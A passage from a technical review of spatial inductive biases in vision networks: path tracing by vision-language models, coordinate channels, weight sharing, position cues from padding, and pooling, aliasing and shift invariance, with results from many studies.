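Large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, still have trouble following a line, even though they are trained on plenty of data and can exchange information across the whole image. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to follow a spiral and list the eight coloured dots along it in order. The researchers kept the length of the line fixed and wound it more tightly, so that neighbouring turns came closer together.

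| | Loose spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

For most models, a growing share of the errors were jumps to the dot at the same angle on the next turn outwards. Doubling the image resolution did not help much, so blur is an unlikely cause. To look for the cause, Hong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. From the features at one dot, the classifiers could always identify that dot's colour. They could identify the colour of the next dot on the path 57 percent of the time when the path was alone, 48 percent with one other path nearby and 37 percent with two. The model's accuracy at tracing the path in these conditions was 100, 98 and 28 percent. The information about how the path continues had already weakened in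 the part of the model that processes the image, and larger versions of that part were little better.

Letting the models reason in text before answering helped unevenly. GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 percentage points on the tightest spirals, while most others gained little. Its reasoning grew from about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) on loose spirals to 3,400 on tight ones. The model stopped following the line step by step and tried to reconstruct the spiral's geometry instead. *TraversalBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness on other paths. Accuracy fell as paths became more complex, and fell most when a path crossed itself.

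Small convolutional filters can't explain these failures, because the models' image encoders use attention. The results are not directly comparable with the Pathfinder results, because the Pathfinder networks trained on up to 900,000 examples of the task, while Hong and colleagues tested general-purpose models without such training. Models released since then may do better.

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, trained networks directly on the tasks and found that locality can be an advantage. In one task, the network must decide whether the number of pressed switches in an image is odd or even. In another, it must follow arrows from switch to switch and update a number by a rule that depends on each switch. The networks trained on images with 2 to 10 switches and were tested on images with up to 20.

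Their own network takes in a small, sharp crop of the image at each step, plus a blurred crop four times as wide that helps it choose where to go next. A recurrent network keeps track of the running answer. It stayed accurate on the longer tasks, while a vision-language model that received the whole image, fine-tuned with a description of the same route, declined sharply. Two further comparisons separate the effect of locality from that of the loop:

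- When the same recurrent network received the full sharp image at every step, with or without the crops, it did about as well on tasks of the trained length but poorly on longer ones.
- When transformers and Mamba received the same sequence of crops as the recurrent network, they also failed on longer tasks.

Madan and colleagues conclude that both local input and a recurrent loop are necessary for handling longer tasks. They argue that a network that receives the whole image can learn a shortcut that works only for the lengths it has trained on. "Necessary" is a strong claim to base on a few artificial tasks, in which the successful network learned by imitating a program that already had the correct route. But the result fits the behaviour of the hGRU, which also repeats a local step and coped with paths longer than those in its training data.

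The advantage disappeared when the task required searching rather than keeping track. The model that saw the whole image was clearly more accurate than the one that moved from crop to crop at detecting whether an image contained a red L among red Ts and green Ls, even with many more distractors than in training. Finding one object doesn't require a running count, so the network gains nothing from visiting places in order and may miss the object.

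## Weight sharing and tasks where position matters

Weight sharing applies the same detector at every position in a convolutional layer, which builds in the assumption that a detector useful at one position is useful at all of them. This assumption can fail when the right output depends on where a pattern appears, or when different regions contain different patterns. If the network lacks only information about position, a simple remedy is to add coordinates to its input. If regions need different detectors, the network needs separate weights for them, which take more data to learn.

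### Painting a pixel at given coordinates

Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, tested a task that depends only on position. The network receives two numbers, x and y, and must paint the pixel at those coordinates on a 64×64 canvas. The dataset has 3,136 possible positions. In the random split, the network trains on four-fifths of them and is tested on the rest. In the quadrant split, it trains on three quadrants and is tested on the fourth.

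The convolutional networks enlarged their maps with six layers of stride 2. The comparison network began with a CoordConv layer, which is an ordinary convolution with two extra input channels. One channel contains each position's row number and the other its column number, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| | Convolution | With coordinate channels |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, random split | 86% at best | 100% |
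| Test accuracy, quadrant split | almost 0% | 100% |
| Training time | over an hour | 10–20 seconds |
| Parameters | about 200,000 | about 7,500 |

Larger convolutional networks, with up to 1.6 million parameters, did no better. On the quadrant split, one reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training positions but got almost every test position wrong, so it had memorised the positions without learning the rule.

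The coordinate network used only 1×1 filters, which cannot move information between positions, so its output at each position depends only on the target coordinates and that position's own coordinates. The first layer can subtract one from the other, and later layers can give a high score where the difference is zero. This rule works just as well in a quadrant that the network never trained on.

The same contrast appeared when the networks had to paint a 9×9 square around the given point. The best convolutional networks reached an overlap of about 0.83 with the correct square after more than two hours of training, while the coordinate network painted it perfectly after about a minute.

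Coordinate channels add few weights. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, and two coordinate channels raise this to 38,016. A locally connected layer with the same channels on a 32×32 map would have 37.7 million. If training sets the weights on the coordinates to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution, so it can learn from the data how much to use position.

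The benefit varied across more realistic tasks. Adding one CoordConv layer to a 50-layer ResNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since an object's class seldom depends on its location. In a test of locating handwritten digits scattered over a canvas, adding coordinates improved the overlap between predicted and correct boxes by 24 percent. Agents that learned to play Atari games did better with coordinates in six of nine games, about the same in two and slightly worse in one. Liu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

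### Faces and speech

Coordinates are less useful when each region needs its own detectors. Goodfellow and colleagues' example was photographs cropped to centre on a face. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a face recognition system that Facebook built around this idea. The system finds 67 landmark points on a face and uses an average 3D head shape to warp the photograph into a frontal view, so that each facial feature appears at nearly the same pixels in every image.

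DeepFace shares weights only in its first two layers of filters, which detect simple edges and textures that can occur anywhere on a face. The next three layers are locally connected, with separate filters at each position. Taigman and colleagues argue that the area between the eyes and eyebrows looks very different from the area between the nose and mouth, and is much more useful for telling people apart. Units in the last of these layers also depend on a 74×74 patch of the 152×152 image. Patches that large have little in common with one another in an aligned face, so sharing weights across them would help little.

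DeepFace has more than 120 million parameters, over 95 percent of them in the locally and fully connected layers. Taigman and colleagues write that they could use three large locally connected layers only because they had a large labelled dataset of four million photographs of more than 4,000 people. The system was 97.35 percent accurate at judging whether two photographs show the same person, and its error was more than 27 percent lower than the previous best. This result does not isolate the effect of using separate weights at each position, because the alignment method and the size of the dataset also contributed.

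In speech recognition, the assumption behind weight sharing holds for small shifts in frequency but not for large ones. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time. People's vocal tracts differ in length, so the same speech sound can be slightly higher or lower in frequency, and a detector should tolerate this. But low and high frequencies contain different patterns, so there is less reason to use one detector across the whole range.

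In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2014), Abdel-Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues proposed limited weight sharing. They slide filters only along the frequency axis and leave variation in timing to a separate statistical model. In limited weight sharing, only positions that feed the same pooling unit share weights, whereas in full weight sharing a filter uses the same weights at every frequency. Limited sharing lets the network have different detectors for different frequency ranges, and pooling still absorbs small shifts within each range.

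This layer has more weights than a convolutional layer and fewer than a locally connected one. In one input format, 15 successive time steps with three measurements each give 45 channels, each covering 40 frequency bands. A filter eight bands wide has 45 × 8 = 360 weights and fits in 33 positions. If each pooling unit covers three positions, there are 11 groups.

| Scheme | Separate sets of weights | Weights per feature map |
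|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 1 | 360 |
| Limited sharing | 11 | 3,960 |
| No sharing | 33 | 11,880 |

Abdel-Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that limited weight sharing makes networks harder to deepen. After such a layer, neighbouring positions can contain the responses of unrelated detectors, so another convolution across them has few meaningful local patterns to detect.

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2014) reports that convolutional networks made 6 to 10 percent fewer errors than fully connected ones on two speech tasks. *Improvements to Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for LVCSR* (2013) reports 4 to 12 percent fewer on large-vocabulary tasks. These figures show that convolution along frequency helps, but not whether limited weight sharing works better than full sharing.

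### Position information from the borders

Convolutional networks retain more information about position than weight sharing suggests. Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse of the painting task, in which the network receives an image with one white pixel and must return its coordinates. One of their networks ended in global pooling. If it had been exactly translation invariant, its average error on the quadrant split could have been no lower than about 11 pixels, the error from always answering with the centre of the test quadrant. Its actual average error was about five pixels, so it must have had some source of position information, such as its strides or the edges of the image.

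The edges of an image alone can be enough for a convolutional network to detect position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right corner of an image. They trained a network with one 5×5 filter followed by global max pooling to tell the two cases apart, and it classified the images perfectly.

Even when a convolution uses the same weights at every position, the maximum of its outputs can depend on where the signal is. For example, a filter with weights 0, 0 and 1 copies each input one position to the left. If a signal of eight samples is 1 at the last sample and 0 elsewhere, the output is 1 at the seventh position, so the maximum is 1. If the 1 is at the first sample instead, its copy would fall at position zero, which doesn't exist, so all the outputs and their maximum are 0.

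How a network handles borders determines how easily this happens. With no padding, the filter stays entirely inside the image. With ordinary zero padding, a border of zeros keeps the output the same size as the input. Circular padding fills the border with pixels from the opposite side. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to reach every pixel.

Kayhan and van Gemert compared these options by having a network look at images of a red and a green block and tell which was on the left. In the training images, the red block was on the left when the pair was near the top and on the right when the pair was near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it, so a network that relied on height would fail on the reversed set. The second column of the table gives the number of windows that contain the outermost sample of a signal, for a filter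 three samples wide. A sample away from the border is always in three windows.

| Border handling | Windows containing the edge sample | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The networks with no padding or ordinary zero padding learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. The networks with circular padding or full convolution could not learn the height, and their accuracy was the same on both test sets. Circular padding did worse than full convolution because it brings in pixels from the other side of the image.

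The effect reaches far into the image. In another test, Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded the corner patches with an increasingly wide black border. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed when the patches were far from the edge, but an 18-layer ResNet could still tell the two positions apart with a 128-pixel border. Every pixel in a standard 224×224 ImageNet image is within 112 pixels of the edge, so a network of this size can use position anywhere in the image.

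Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, not to predict position. They froze each network and trained one small 3×3 layer on its feature maps to produce the same left-to-right gradient for every image. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the pixels is perfect and about 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

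The small layer scored 0.01 when given the photographs themselves, 0.74 with features from VGG16, and 0.93 with features from a 152-layer ResNet. The ResNet features gave 0.99 on a blank white image, so the position information cannot have come from the picture's content. This information was strongest in the deepest layers, where VGG16's features scored 0.66, compared with 0.10 in the earliest ones. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its overall score from 0.74 to 0.38.

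The two studies seem to disagree about networks without padding because they test different things. Islam and colleagues tested whether anything in a network's output marks the image border. Without padding, every output comes from a complete window of real pixels, so a blank image produces the same value everywhere and the border is unmarked. Kayhan and van Gemert's networks pooled over the whole map, which lets position matter in another way. A corner pixel appears in only one window, always in the same place within it, so some filters never respond to an object in the corner as they would elsewhere.

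Position information can help with segmentation. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch to segment photographs and got an mIoU of 23.1 with zero padding and 12.3 without. Features from the segmentation network also gave a position score of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the classifier, which suggests that networks encode more position information when the task requires it. The drop in mIoU probably overstates the value of position, because each unpadded 3×3 layer also trims the map on every side, which loses information near the borders.

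When an object's location is irrelevant, position information can reduce accuracy. Kayhan and van Gemert replaced ordinary zero padding with full convolution in a 50-layer ResNet. Accuracy rose from 26.4 to 31.1 percent with 50 training images per ImageNet class, but was about the same with the full dataset. On UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 short videos of human actions, the same change improved a 34-layer network from 37.0 to 46.9 percent. With few examples, location and class are often linked by chance, and a network that can use position may learn those links. Training the 50-layer network with full convolution took 15 percent longer.

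People tend to photograph their subject in the centre, with the sky at the top, and Kayhan and van Gemert think a network should use location when it distinguishes the classes. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, likewise found that position information can help or hurt, depending on the task.

Networks can still need coordinate inputs even though their borders provide information about position. Liu and colleagues' painting networks had borders too, yet they never fully learned the task. A network may be able to recover position from its borders, but this may be much harder to learn than reading it from an input channel.

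### Removing weight sharing on photographs

Location matters somewhat in photographs, so separate weights at each position might help. Pogodin, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, tested this by training convolutional and locally connected versions of the same ResNets. They were interested in locally connected networks because real neurons cannot copy their connection strengths to one another.

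Without data augmentation, the locally connected networks did much worse than the convolutional ones. All the networks in the table were trained on randomly shifted images. In the third row, each batch (the group of images used for one weight update) contained 16 differently shifted copies of each image. The last two rows come from networks whose weights the researchers partly averaged during training.

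| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| Locally connected | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% | 46.7% |
| Locally connected, 16 shifted copies | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Locally connected, averaged every 10 batches | 85.1% | 55.7% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| Locally connected, averaged every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% | 61.7% |

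Training on shifted copies of each image pushes filters at different positions to respond alike, but even 16 copies closed only about half of the gap. Pogodin and colleagues estimated that doing the same on ImageNet would take almost three months on their hardware.

In the crossover example earlier in the report, separate weights overtook shared ones once there was enough data. These results show no sign of that. Shared weights led by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16.8 on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images. The comparison is loose because the networks differed and the ImageNet figures come from a single run, but more than a million ordinary photographs were evidently not enough for separate weights to do better in this design. DeepFace had several million photographs, and the regions in those did differ.

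Averaging worked much better than adding shifted copies. The networks' filters were three pixels wide, and Pogodin and colleagues averaged the weights of units whose positions were a multiple of three apart, which left nine separate sets of weights per channel instead of one. When they averaged after every batch, accuracy was within two points of the convolutional network's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and three points higher on TinyImageNet. Exact sharing across all positions is therefore not essential, but most of the benefit disappears if nothing keeps the weights similar.

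Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, reached a more favourable conclusion about separate weights. They trained networks with three convolutional or locally connected layers and shifted the training images by varying amounts. They state that networks without weight sharing match standard ones when trained on shifted images. On handwritten digits, the best accuracies were close, at 99.3 and 99.2 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, the convolutional network was more accurate at every amount of shifting, with a best accuracy of 77.4 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for the locally connected network.

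Their data also show that weight sharing alone does not make a classifier robust to shifts. When the networks were trained on unshifted digits and tested on digits shifted by up to a quarter of the image, accuracy fell from about 99 percent to 36.7 percent with sharing and 37.2 percent without. Both networks ended in fully connected layers, which can learn to depend on position. Training with shifts of up to 30 percent raised these accuracies to 99.1 and 98.5 percent.

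Training on shifted images also made the separate filters more alike, and larger shifts had a larger effect. Rotating the images did not make the filters more alike, and adding noise did so only when the noise was very strong. The network thus learned an approximate form of weight sharing from the shifted images.

### Partial and adjustable sharing

Several designs fall between one filter for all positions and a separate filter for each. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2017), in *Locally Smoothed Neural Networks*, use one shared filter V and multiply it at each position p by a single number U(p):

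W(p) = U(p) · V

If every U(p) is 1, this is an ordinary convolution. Pang and colleagues set U(p) with a bell curve over the image, whose centre and spread let the layer emphasise one region and ignore the rest. A 5×5 filter fits in 576 positions on a 28×28 image, so a locally connected layer needs 14,400 weights. A convolution needs 25, and this design needs 30 if training sets the curve's five parameters directly. In their experiments, a small network computed the curve from each image instead, and the design outperformed both convolution and locally connected layers on variants of a handwritten digit dataset that they built for the purpose.

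A single shared filter whose strength varies by position could not detect eyes in one place and mouths in another. Pang and colleagues point out that the method extends to a position-dependent mixture of d shared filters. With d = 2 and a freely chosen mixing number for each filter at each position, the example would need 2 × (576 + 25) = 1,202 weights. With d = 25, the mixtures can produce any 5×5 filter at every position, so the layer is as flexible as a locally connected one.

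The same question arises for vision transformers, which get position information from embeddings added to each patch. Bruintjes's (2026) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Learning with Spatial Biases in Vision Models*, found that whether this information helps depends on the dataset. It helps with photographs in which the subject is usually centred. But in satellite images a river can appear anywhere, and a model does worse if it learns to associate rivers with the centre. The thesis proposes Auto-PE, which learns how strongly to apply the position embeddings and can turn them off. An ordinary vision transformer can also learn to ignore its embeddings, but Bruintjes found that models with Auto-PE did better.

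## Pooling and the loss of exact position

Coordinate channels and position embeddings give a network more information about position. Pooling removes some, and how much depends on which of its three effects is involved: summarising neighbourhoods, shrinking the map or widening the receptive fields of later layers. These effects can occur separately. Max pooling with a stride of 1 summarises without shrinking, a convolution with a stride of 2 shrinks without taking a maximum, and dilated convolution widens receptive fields without summarising or shrinking. The usual argument for pooling is that summarising makes a network tolerate small shifts, but most of the problems come from shrinking the map.

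### What a shift of one sample can do

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with a signal of eight samples. The table shows the signal before and after a shift of one step to the left, with the first sample moving to the end. The last row adds a slight blur, explained below.

| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
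| Maximum of each pair | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Maximum, blur, then every second value | 0.5 1 0.5 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

In the earlier bump example, a shift either left the pooled values unchanged or moved them by one place. Here the shift changes the values themselves. Even their average over the whole map doubles from 0.5 to 1, so a classifier that ends in global average pooling receives a different number for the same pattern.

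Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every adjacent pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is equivariant. The second step keeps every other value, so its output depends on where it starts. Starting at the first value gives 0 1 0 1, and starting at the second gives 1 1 1 1.

According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, a grid of samples can represent a repeating pattern only if it takes at least two samples per cycle. Faster patterns show up in the samples as slower ones that were not in the original signal, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films. The signal 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 is the sum of three parts: a constant 0.75, a slow wave (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, repeated) and a fast alternation (−0.25, 0.25, repeated). Keeping every second value takes only one sample per cycle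 of the alternation, which therefore becomes a constant −0.25 or 0.25, depending on which values are kept. The average of the kept values is then either 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

### How often a one-pixel shift changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show that a network with a stride of 1 throughout and global pooling at the end is exactly invariant to shifts, because a shift only rearranges the values that the pooling adds up. With larger strides, exact invariance generally holds only for shifts that are multiples of the output stride. They put the output stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts meets this condition.

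They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the predicted class changed. In one test, they shifted the crop window. In the other, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224×224 background and moved it within that background. The table gives results for networks trained in two software packages.

| Network | Shifted crop | Small picture on black |
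|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The two versions of an image look the same to people, and Azulay and Weiss did not search for the most damaging shift. The sensitivity increased with depth. When they trained classifiers on features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5 percent of the time.

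The networks had trained on random crops, so they were as likely to receive an image as a shifted copy of it. Azulay and Weiss found that they became invariant to shifts only for images like those in the training set. ImageNet photographs tend to be framed in similar ways, and almost all its Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. For test images whose features closely matched their ten nearest training images, a shift almost never changed the prediction, but for the least typical images it did so nearly 30 percent of the time. Training on shifted copies is therefore less effective than building the symmetry into the network, and the gap is largest for images unlike the training data.

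A network without subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant even for image sizes not used in training. Its accuracy was about 80 percent, similar to that of a version with subsampling. However, Zhang calculates that removing the strides from a VGG network and dilating its filters to compensate would multiply the computation in successive stages by 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### Blurring before subsampling

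The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes the patterns that the coarser grid cannot represent. In max pooling, Zhang adds the blur after taking the maximum and before subsampling. In the example, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. This cancels the fast alternation, since −¼ + ½ − ¼ = 0, and both versions of the signal then average 0.75. The same method replaces a convolution with a stride of 2 with a convolution with a stride of 1, followed by the nonlinear step, a blur and subsampling. Average pooling, which LeCun's early networks used, is already a weak blur. Designers moved to max pooling because it gave better accuracy, and Zhang's method keeps the maximum.

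On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 gave the same answer to two randomly shifted versions of an image 89.20 percent of the time. With a blur five pixels wide, this rose to 91.31 percent, and accuracy rose from 76.16 to 77.04 percent. The gain in accuracy was surprising because blurring removes information. Doubling the number of layers instead raised agreement between the two answers by only 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2.

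The effect was larger on CIFAR-10 when training included no shifted images. The consistency of a VGG network rose from 88.1 to 98.1 percent with a seven-pixel blur, and its accuracy on shifted test images rose from 87.4 to 93.0 percent. When training did include shifts, consistency rose from 96.6 to 98.8 percent, but accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8 to 93.2 percent. When Zhang let training adjust the blur filters, accuracy stayed about the same, but consistency fell from 98.4 to 97.3 percent for the five-pixel blur. The usual training objective rewards correct labels but not giving the same answer to shifted copies of a new image.

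Blurring only partly solves the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on small pictures against a black background, and a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15 percent of the time. They trace this to the nonlinear steps that follow the subsampling. For example, a row of seven samples with a single spike can be blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Keeping every second value then gives 0 4 4 0 if the spike is at the fourth sample and 1 6 1 0 if it is at the third. Both sum to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. Whether a network is invariant therefore depends on its learned weights, even with blurring in every layer.

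Another approach chooses the sampling grid based on the values. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) does this with adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps whichever of the possible grids has the largest values overall. In the example it would keep 1 1 1 1 both times, because a shift swaps the values on the two grids and the method still picks the larger set. This makes a network perfectly invariant to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edges, without any blur. When a camera moves, however, some of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that models built to be robust to wrap-around shifts still failed 11 percent of the time under realistic one-pixel shifts.

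They also tested much larger models, including OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2. In these models, a realistic one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representation of about 40 percent of test images. This is evidence that training on billions of images does not remove the sensitivity, but the figures aren't comparable with the prediction changes above, because a representation can change without changing the predicted class.

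In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) interpolated the map onto a finer grid before each nonlinear step, and after it removed the high frequencies and returned to the original grid. They applied this to XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers and attention that compares channels instead of positions. The table shows ImageNet results for the 26-million-parameter version, with wrap-around shifts.

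| | Standard | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same prediction after a whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Same prediction after a half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift (up to 6 pixels each way) | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The standard model loses 11 points of accuracy when an adversary chooses the shift. The alias-free model loses almost nothing and was also the most robust of the models compared under realistic shifts, but it takes seven times as long to train. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, though it did better than XCiT and two other hybrid designs under shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Even a transformer without pooling layers subsamples when it cuts the image into patches.

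### Networks without pooling

If pooling matters because it shrinks the feature map, a strided convolution can replace it. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Striving for Simplicity* with three networks on CIFAR-10. In one variant, they removed the pooling layers and increased the stride of the preceding convolutions. In another, they replaced each pooling layer with a convolution of stride 2. Because these new convolutions add weights, they also trained a control that has the extra convolutions and keeps the pooling. The table shows error rates without data augmentation.

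| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Pooling dropped, larger stride | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Convolution in place of pooling | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Extra convolution and pooling | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

Dropping the maximum while still downsampling raises the error by 0.5 to 1 point, so taking the maximum has some value. A learned convolution provides the same benefit, with about equal errors in the last two rows. On ImageNet, a network without pooling had an error of 41.2 percent, close to the 40.7 percent of the network that won the 2012 contest, and used about a sixth as many parameters. Springenberg and colleagues call that experiment a proof of concept.

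*Towards Principled Design of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports the opposite result, with pooling outperforming strided convolution across architectures and datasets. It argues that replacing pooling adds layers, which can push a network past the best depth for a fixed number of parameters. The two results are compatible if replacing pooling is worthwhile only when the number of parameters is allowed to grow.

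Whether pooling makes a network tolerant to small distortions is a separate question from whether it improves accuracy. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) distorted ImageNet photographs by moving a 5×5 grid of control points by up to 10 pixels in each direction and smoothly stretching the image between them. It measured how much each layer's response changed, as a fraction of the typical distance between the responses to two unrelated photographs.

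Before training, networks with max pooling were more stable than networks with strided convolutions, as the textbook account predicts. After training, the two had nearly the same stability at every layer, since the networks without pooling had become more stable and those with pooling less stable. On CIFAR-10, networks using five ways of shrinking the map, including keeping one value in four, also ended up with similar stability. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling initially provides too much stability, which training has to counteract.

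They attribute the learned stability mainly to smooth filters, in which neighbouring weights are similar. A smooth filter acts like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so it partly does what pooling does. Networks that started from smoother random filters were more stable, and networks trained to recognise more strongly distorted digits learned smoother filters. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because filters also became smoother in the networks with pooling, whose stability fell.

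In a further test, they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and the networks kept very different patterns of stability depending on how they downsampled their feature maps. Pooling's bias toward stability therefore behaves like a prior that data can override, but only when the labels are related to the images. The infinitely strong prior that Goodfellow and colleagues describe applies to a single layer, and the layers around it can adapt.

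These results are compatible with the one-pixel failures. Ruderman and colleagues measured average changes in the response, and a small average change can still move an image across the boundary between two classes.

### The shape of the pooling window

Pooling also decides which parts of the image a network combines early. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, measure this by splitting the pixels into two sets, I and J, and writing the network's output h as a sum of products:

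h(x) = g₁(x_I)·g′₁(x_J) + g₂(x_I)·g′₂(x_J) + … + g_R(x_I)·g′_R(x_J)

Each g depends only on the pixels in I, and each g′ only on those in J. The separation rank is the smallest R for which the output can be written this way. If it is 1, the output is a single product, and the network cannot model any dependence between the pixels in I and those in J. A higher rank allows it to model stronger dependence.

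Their theorem covers convolutional arithmetic circuits, networks that pool by multiplying values. With 2×2 windows, the highest rank the network can reach grows exponentially with the number of 2×2 blocks that the split divides. In a 32×32 image with two features per pixel, splitting the pixels like the black and white squares of a chessboard divides all 256 blocks, so the rank can reach at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Splitting the image into top and bottom halves divides none of them, so the rank cannot exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which was at most 128 in their experiments. A network of moderate size can therefore model complex dependence between neighbouring pixels but only simple dependence between the two halves.

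Other pooling windows give a network other inductive biases. Cohen and Shashua compared a network that pools each position with its mirror images across the vertical and horizontal midlines to one that uses square windows. Given images of random blobs with holes, the networks had to judge how solid a blob was, which depends on neighbouring pixels, or how symmetric it was. The square windows did clearly better on solidity and the mirror windows on symmetry. The same was true of networks with ReLU and max or average pooling, which the theorem does not cover.

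These networks had only 1×1 filters, so pooling was the only operation that combined positions. In an ordinary network, 3×3 filters also mix neighbouring positions, which probably makes the shape of the pooling windows less important. Still, the experiment shows that a poor result on a long-range task can come from which positions the network pools together, and that a designer who knows the relevant symmetry can correct this without adding weights.

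### Recognising objects without their arrangement

In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) went further than pooling by completely destroying position in the later layers of a network. Before each convolution in these layers, they randomly shuffled the positions in every feature map. The order differed between maps and changed at every training step, so the filters could not learn which features were next to each other. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

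| Layers with shuffled input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.10% |
| Last 4, in training and testing | 74.07% |
| Last 4, in testing only | 23.49% |
| Last 7, in training and testing | 71.44% |
| Last 10, in training and testing | 57.05% |

The fall to 23.49 percent shows that a normally trained network uses spatial arrangement in its last layers. The rows above and below it show that a network can learn to do almost as well without using that arrangement.

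The size of the images probably explains much of this. The first six convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16, together with the two pooling layers between them, have a receptive field 32 pixels wide, the full width of a CIFAR-100 image. The channels can therefore encode much of the information about which part is where before the shuffling starts. On ImageNet, where the same layers would span only a seventh of the width of a 224-pixel image, networks tolerated less shuffling. ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points when Fan and colleagues shuffled only the last 6 percent of its layers, although VGG-16 gained half a point with the last 8 percent shuffled.

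Shuffling reduced accuracy much more for locating objects than for naming them. Fan and colleagues trained a network to draw a box around each object and label it, and shuffled the input to the last layer of its feature extractor. Its mean average precision, the standard score for this task, fell from 50 to 34 percent. The share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box rose from 14.2 to 28.4 percent, while the share with the right class, regardless of the box, stayed at about 73 percent. Segmentation needs even more precise positions, and segmentation networks have to recover the resolution that pooling and strides remove.

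Good classification scores are thus weak evidence that pooling is harmless, which was part of Geoffrey Hinton's objection to it. In a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called pooling a big mistake and its success a disaster. The worry is that a network that detects eyes, a nose and a mouth but loses their positions could accept a face with its parts in the wrong places.

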